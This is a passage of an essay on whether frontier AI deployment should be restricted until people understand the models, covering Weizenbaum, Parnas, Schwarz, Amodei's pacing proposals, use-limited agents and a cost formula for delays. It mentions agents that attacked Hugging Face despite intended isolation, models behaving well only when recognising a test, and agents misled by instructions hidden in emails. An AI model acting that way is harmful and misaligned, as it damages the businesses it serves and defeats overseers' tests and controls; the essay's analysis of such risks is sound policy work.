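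Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came very close to the single-understander requirement in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He described large programs that teams had patched together over many years. By the time an organisation relied on such a program, most of its programmers had left, and no single person or small team could still understand it. People were making decisions by rules that nobody could state, and they were afraid to change the program much.

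Weizenbaum's proposed restriction was narrower than his complaint. He wanted people to avoid, or at least think very hard about, uses of computers with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. He thought people should give up such a use if it met no pressing human need, or if they could easily meet that need in another way. His example was speech recognition software, which he feared governments would use to listen in on telephone calls. Such software does make recorded calls easier to search, but it also lets people who can't use their hands write letters. His concern was reasonable, but following his advice would have meant giving up that benefit.

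David Parnas, a software engineer, argued for restricting one system. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, and he explained why in a set of short essays. The programmers couldn't know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. Nobody could test the whole system realistically without a nuclear war, and in a real attack there would be no time to correct mistakes. Large programs usually become reliable through use and repair, but this one would have had to work the first time. Parnas concluded that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust it.

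Parnas had no general objection to military software and had helped the US Navy with the programs for one of its aircraft. He argued that nobody could have justified confidence in the effects of the missile software, but he did not say that one person had to understand it. Developers today are in roughly the same position with high-stakes tasks that no model has yet performed. Another official panel answered that engineers could divide the defence into groups of weapons that worked fairly independently, test the groups separately and infer how the whole would perform. That is a good answer if the groups are independent.

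Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that people can keep meaningful control of weapons that use AI to choose targets. She gives three reasons in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog. People tend to trust a computer's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it. A commander would need clear insight into an AI system's data and logic to keep real authority over a decision, but the system may reach it by calculations that even its programmers can't follow. Some weapons already detect, evaluate and respond to threats within seconds, which leaves almost no time to intervene.

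Only the second of these reasons is about understanding. Even if researchers could explain every output of a targeting system, its operator would still have only a few seconds to decide and would tend to trust the screen. A restriction based on those two problems shouldn't end just because someone understands the weapon. Schwarz also warns against assuming that a legal definition of human control would preserve moral judgment.

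### Who calls for restraint now

Dario Amodei has tied restraint to understanding more directly than any other head of a frontier developer. In his 2025 essay on interpretability, he wrote that he was very concerned about deploying extremely capable systems without a better grasp of how they work. He expected such systems as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". But he didn't ask for a prohibition. He thought it was too early even to legally require companies to run interpretability tests, because nobody could yet say what such a law should require.

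By September 2026, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process that could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that agents as misaligned as the attackers but more capable could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The first reason rests partly on a lack of understanding, but the second mostly doesn't, since people could know why agents attack and still be unable to stop them.

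*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei would use the extra time for interpretability, alignment with human values, testing and improving the companies' own operations. He calls the goal "pacing the frontier" and refers readers to an open letter of the same name. He distinguishes pacing from halting, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

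The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, goes further. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. They objected to future systems, not to the models on sale. They would lift the prohibition only with strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably. Better understanding might help to produce that consensus, but the signatories didn't require it, and one well-informed person could never meet their conditions alone.

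### Kinds of restriction

To justify a permanent ban, the argument would also have to show either that nobody will ever understand these models well enough or that understanding them wouldn't help. Schwarz's points about speed and misplaced trust would support the second claim for some weapons. They give much less reason to ban a model that drafts reports, because the person reading the draft can spend an hour on it.

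The argument much better fits a delay until somebody passes a test of understanding, because the restriction would end when the reason for it did. It also fits limits on use. Carmakers already define an "operational design domain" for automated driving, meaning the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which the system is meant to drive. Outside them, a human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a moral operational design domain, which also covers what a system ought to do. For example, a hammer can injure somebody, but its acceptable use is to drive in nails.

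Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask designers to define this domain explicitly and add safeguards that keep the system inside it, such as the software that stops some drones from leaving a permitted area. They admit that the moral boundaries will stay blurred, partly because people disagree about them, so they want people to remain free to decide that using an AI system is unacceptable in some contexts. Opacity already limits the use of AI in a few areas. Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to be able to explain some mortgage decisions, so they can't use models that nobody can explain for those decisions.

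Axios reported that OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's full ability to attack computer systems for a small group of testers. OpenAI did this because it knew what the model could do. A lack of understanding would also support restricted access, because a few skilled users can find and report faults before everyone else encounters them. But restricted access protects only against the people it keeps out, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

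Slower development is the restriction hardest to derive from a requirement about deployment. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, distinguished the two in his reply to Amodei. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

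However, a developer that uses a new model to build the next one is already deploying it. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model in this way, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model. The argument supports this limit fairly directly, because it restricts a single use for the sake of understanding. Anthropic also delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, a purpose only partly related to understanding.

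### One model in two uses

Suppose a school runs a new frontier model on a computer with no network connection and uses it only to help pupils spell. The software gives the model one sentence at a time, accepts only words from a fixed dictionary as output, and displays those words as suggestions. The pupil decides whether to use them.

Nobody knows how the model chooses its suggestions or the full extent of its abilities. It may be able to break into a bank, but in this use the worst it can do is suggest the wrong words from the dictionary. The teacher can test it on last year's essays to see whether it wrongly corrects dialect words or foreign surnames. Even a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could do little harm here. The teacher understands the effects well enough to answer for them, so steps 1 and 2 give no reason to hold the model back.

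Suppose a furniture company gives the same model its passwords for email, payroll, customer records and the bank, and asks it to handle suppliers' invoices. The model reads messages from strangers, some of which may contain instructions designed to mislead it. It can send money, delete records and write to customers. The finance director knows no more than the teacher about how the model works, but unlike the teacher, she can't say what the worst outcome would be.

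Testing would help her less than she might hope. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 does serious damage, she should expect a serious incident about every 50 days. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 test actions in a row without serious damage, which is 150 days of the agent's work. The tests would also have to resemble real use so closely that the model couldn't tell the difference, and swindlers would keep inventing messages that the tests didn't include.

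The company could wait, or it could take away most of the agent's passwords. The agent might read invoices and prepare payments of up to €500 each to known suppliers, with the bank enforcing a limit of 20 payments a day. The most it could pay out wrongly would be €10,000 a day, to firms the company can telephone. The finance director can answer for that without learning anything new about the model. But she is relying on the limits to work, and she has to trust somebody who can check them. Such limits can fail, since OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

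The moral part of the domain is harder to settle. A technician could take a few minutes to set the permissions for the agent to sort employees' sick notes as well, but some employees would think it wrong to give a machine that job, however accurate it was. Understanding the model better would not settle whether they are right.

### What a delay costs and what it buys

A delay can lead to deaths if the model would have helped scientists find treatments sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later.

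A rough calculation helps to show when a delay is worth its cost. Let b be the good that a release would do each month, and m the length of the delay in months. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious hidden fault, d the chance that people find the fault during the delay, and L the loss if they don't. If finding the fault prevents the loss, the delay does more good than harm when

p × d × L > m × b.

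With p at 1 percent, d at 50 percent and a delay of two months, L has to be greater than 400 months of benefit, or about 33 years, to justify the delay. A faulty spelling aid could never do that much damage, but an agent that spread through the computers of thousands of companies might. Nobody knows p for a frontier model, so the formula can't settle a real case, but people have some control over d. If they learn nothing during the delay, d is zero and the delay achieves nothing, however dangerous the model is.

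That was Amodei's objection to the pause in AI development that some researchers proposed in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, and he compares studying the models of that period for these risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, d has risen since 2023. Narrow restrictions also give up less than general ones, because they leave most of b in place. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, its staff can still use the new model for research on security and safety.

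### Rivals who do not wait

A developer that waits may lose to one that doesn't. In 2025 Amodei expected that if the United States and China reached very powerful AI at the same time, competition between them would make any slowdown essentially impossible. He hoped that chip export controls would give democracies a lead, part of which they could "spend" on interpretability. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's 2026 proposal by refusing to slow down and saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

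In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough that competition with China alone isn't a very strong objection to a pause. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The question is useful because anyone who answers no objects to waiting even if rivals wait too.

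A reckless deployment also doesn't become responsible because rivals are reckless too. A bus company isn't entitled to run buses with untested brakes because its competitor does. But if passengers would otherwise take the competitor's more dangerous buses, running slightly safer ones might save lives. Amodei defends his company similarly, arguing that a careful developer can make the whole industry safer. That can justify deployment, but only if the rivals' models really are worse, and the developer has an interest in believing that they are.

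The objection is much weaker against limits on use. The furniture company loses nothing to China by keeping its bank password from an agent. Competitors that share theirs may save some money on clerks, but an expensive mistake by one of their agents could wipe out the savings.

### Learning by using

Another objection is that nobody can understand a system's effects until people use it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's view that developers have to test products such as self-driving cars in real conditions to find failures they can learn from. Parnas said something similar about large programs. A ban on use could therefore last longer by delaying the understanding needed to lift it.

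But learning by use works best when failures are small, frequent and easy to notice. If a spelling aid miscorrects a surname, someone complains the same day, but an agent may leak a customer database only once, and the company may not find out until a year later. Cotra also mentions that people may be reluctant to be guinea pigs, which is a reason to begin with those who have agreed. Researchers can also learn a good deal from models already on the market, so they don't always need to release the next one.

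Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, writes that research could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them. He recommends that companies release their rules about risk early and steadily improve them. This doesn't support releasing models early, because a company can replace a poor rule within months but can't take back a customer database that an agent has leaked.

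### When the restriction should end

There is no agreed way to tell when a delay "until somebody understands the model" should end. Amodei's November proposals would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no figures and would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's six-week delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

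The complaint about checking is fair, and evaluators inside the companies partly address it. Anthropic has begun working with some. Mowshowitz reports that companies have let evaluators in without giving them all the access employees have.

The lack of an exact threshold is a weaker objection. Nobody can say at which minute of the evening it becomes too dark to cycle without lights, but midnight is too dark. Likewise, the furniture company's finance director, with all the passwords handed over, clearly understands too little. People can also set tests for particular uses. Before an agent starts on 200 new tasks, those responsible for it could write down which tasks they expect it to get wrong and what damage the mistakes will do. An inspector would then run the tasks. If the agent does serious damage on a task they had marked as safe, they don't yet understand its effects.

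Such a test would expose ignorance better than it would prove understanding. If a system completes 200 tasks without serious damage, the arithmetic used for drug trials shows only that its rate of serious damage is probably below 1.5 percent. A rate of 1.5 percent may be acceptable for drafting invitations, but it is far too high for handling a bank account. A fixed wait of 60 or 90 days is much easier for an inspector to check, but unless the agency extends it, it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything.

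### Whether "one person" adds anything

A critic could accept every restriction the argument supports and still say that none of them depends on how many people understand the model. Suppose twelve specialists can together answer every relevant question about a model, though none of them can answer more than a few. The developer should delay the release until they have met, compared notes and written an assessment, which might take a fortnight. Now suppose one engineer knows everything that anyone knows about a model, but nobody can say how it will behave with other people's money. The developer should delay that release much longer.

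The critic's logic is correct. General release of a frontier model involves things nobody understands, so neither one person nor a group meets the requirement.

The people who call for restraint don't seem to require that one person understand the whole system either. Parnas, Amodei and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence don't ask for this. Weizenbaum complained that not even a small team understood the programs he described, which suggests that a small team would have satisfied him. Schwarz comes closest to requiring it, since she thinks whoever decides on the use of force needs clear insight into the system, but she is writing about a decision that one commander often makes alone.

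The defender can still argue that it matters who receives the understanding. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) objects that Amodei never says to whom he would explain the models. She quotes his admission that Anthropic's staff still choose what to include in their long reports and what to leave out. The objection also applies to companies that use the models. If a researcher finds out when an agent will obey a swindler's email, the furniture company is no safer until someone explains this to its finance director in terms she can use. The demand for one informed person could justify delaying a deployment until she has been briefed, but any longer delay has to be justified by the questions that nobody can answer.
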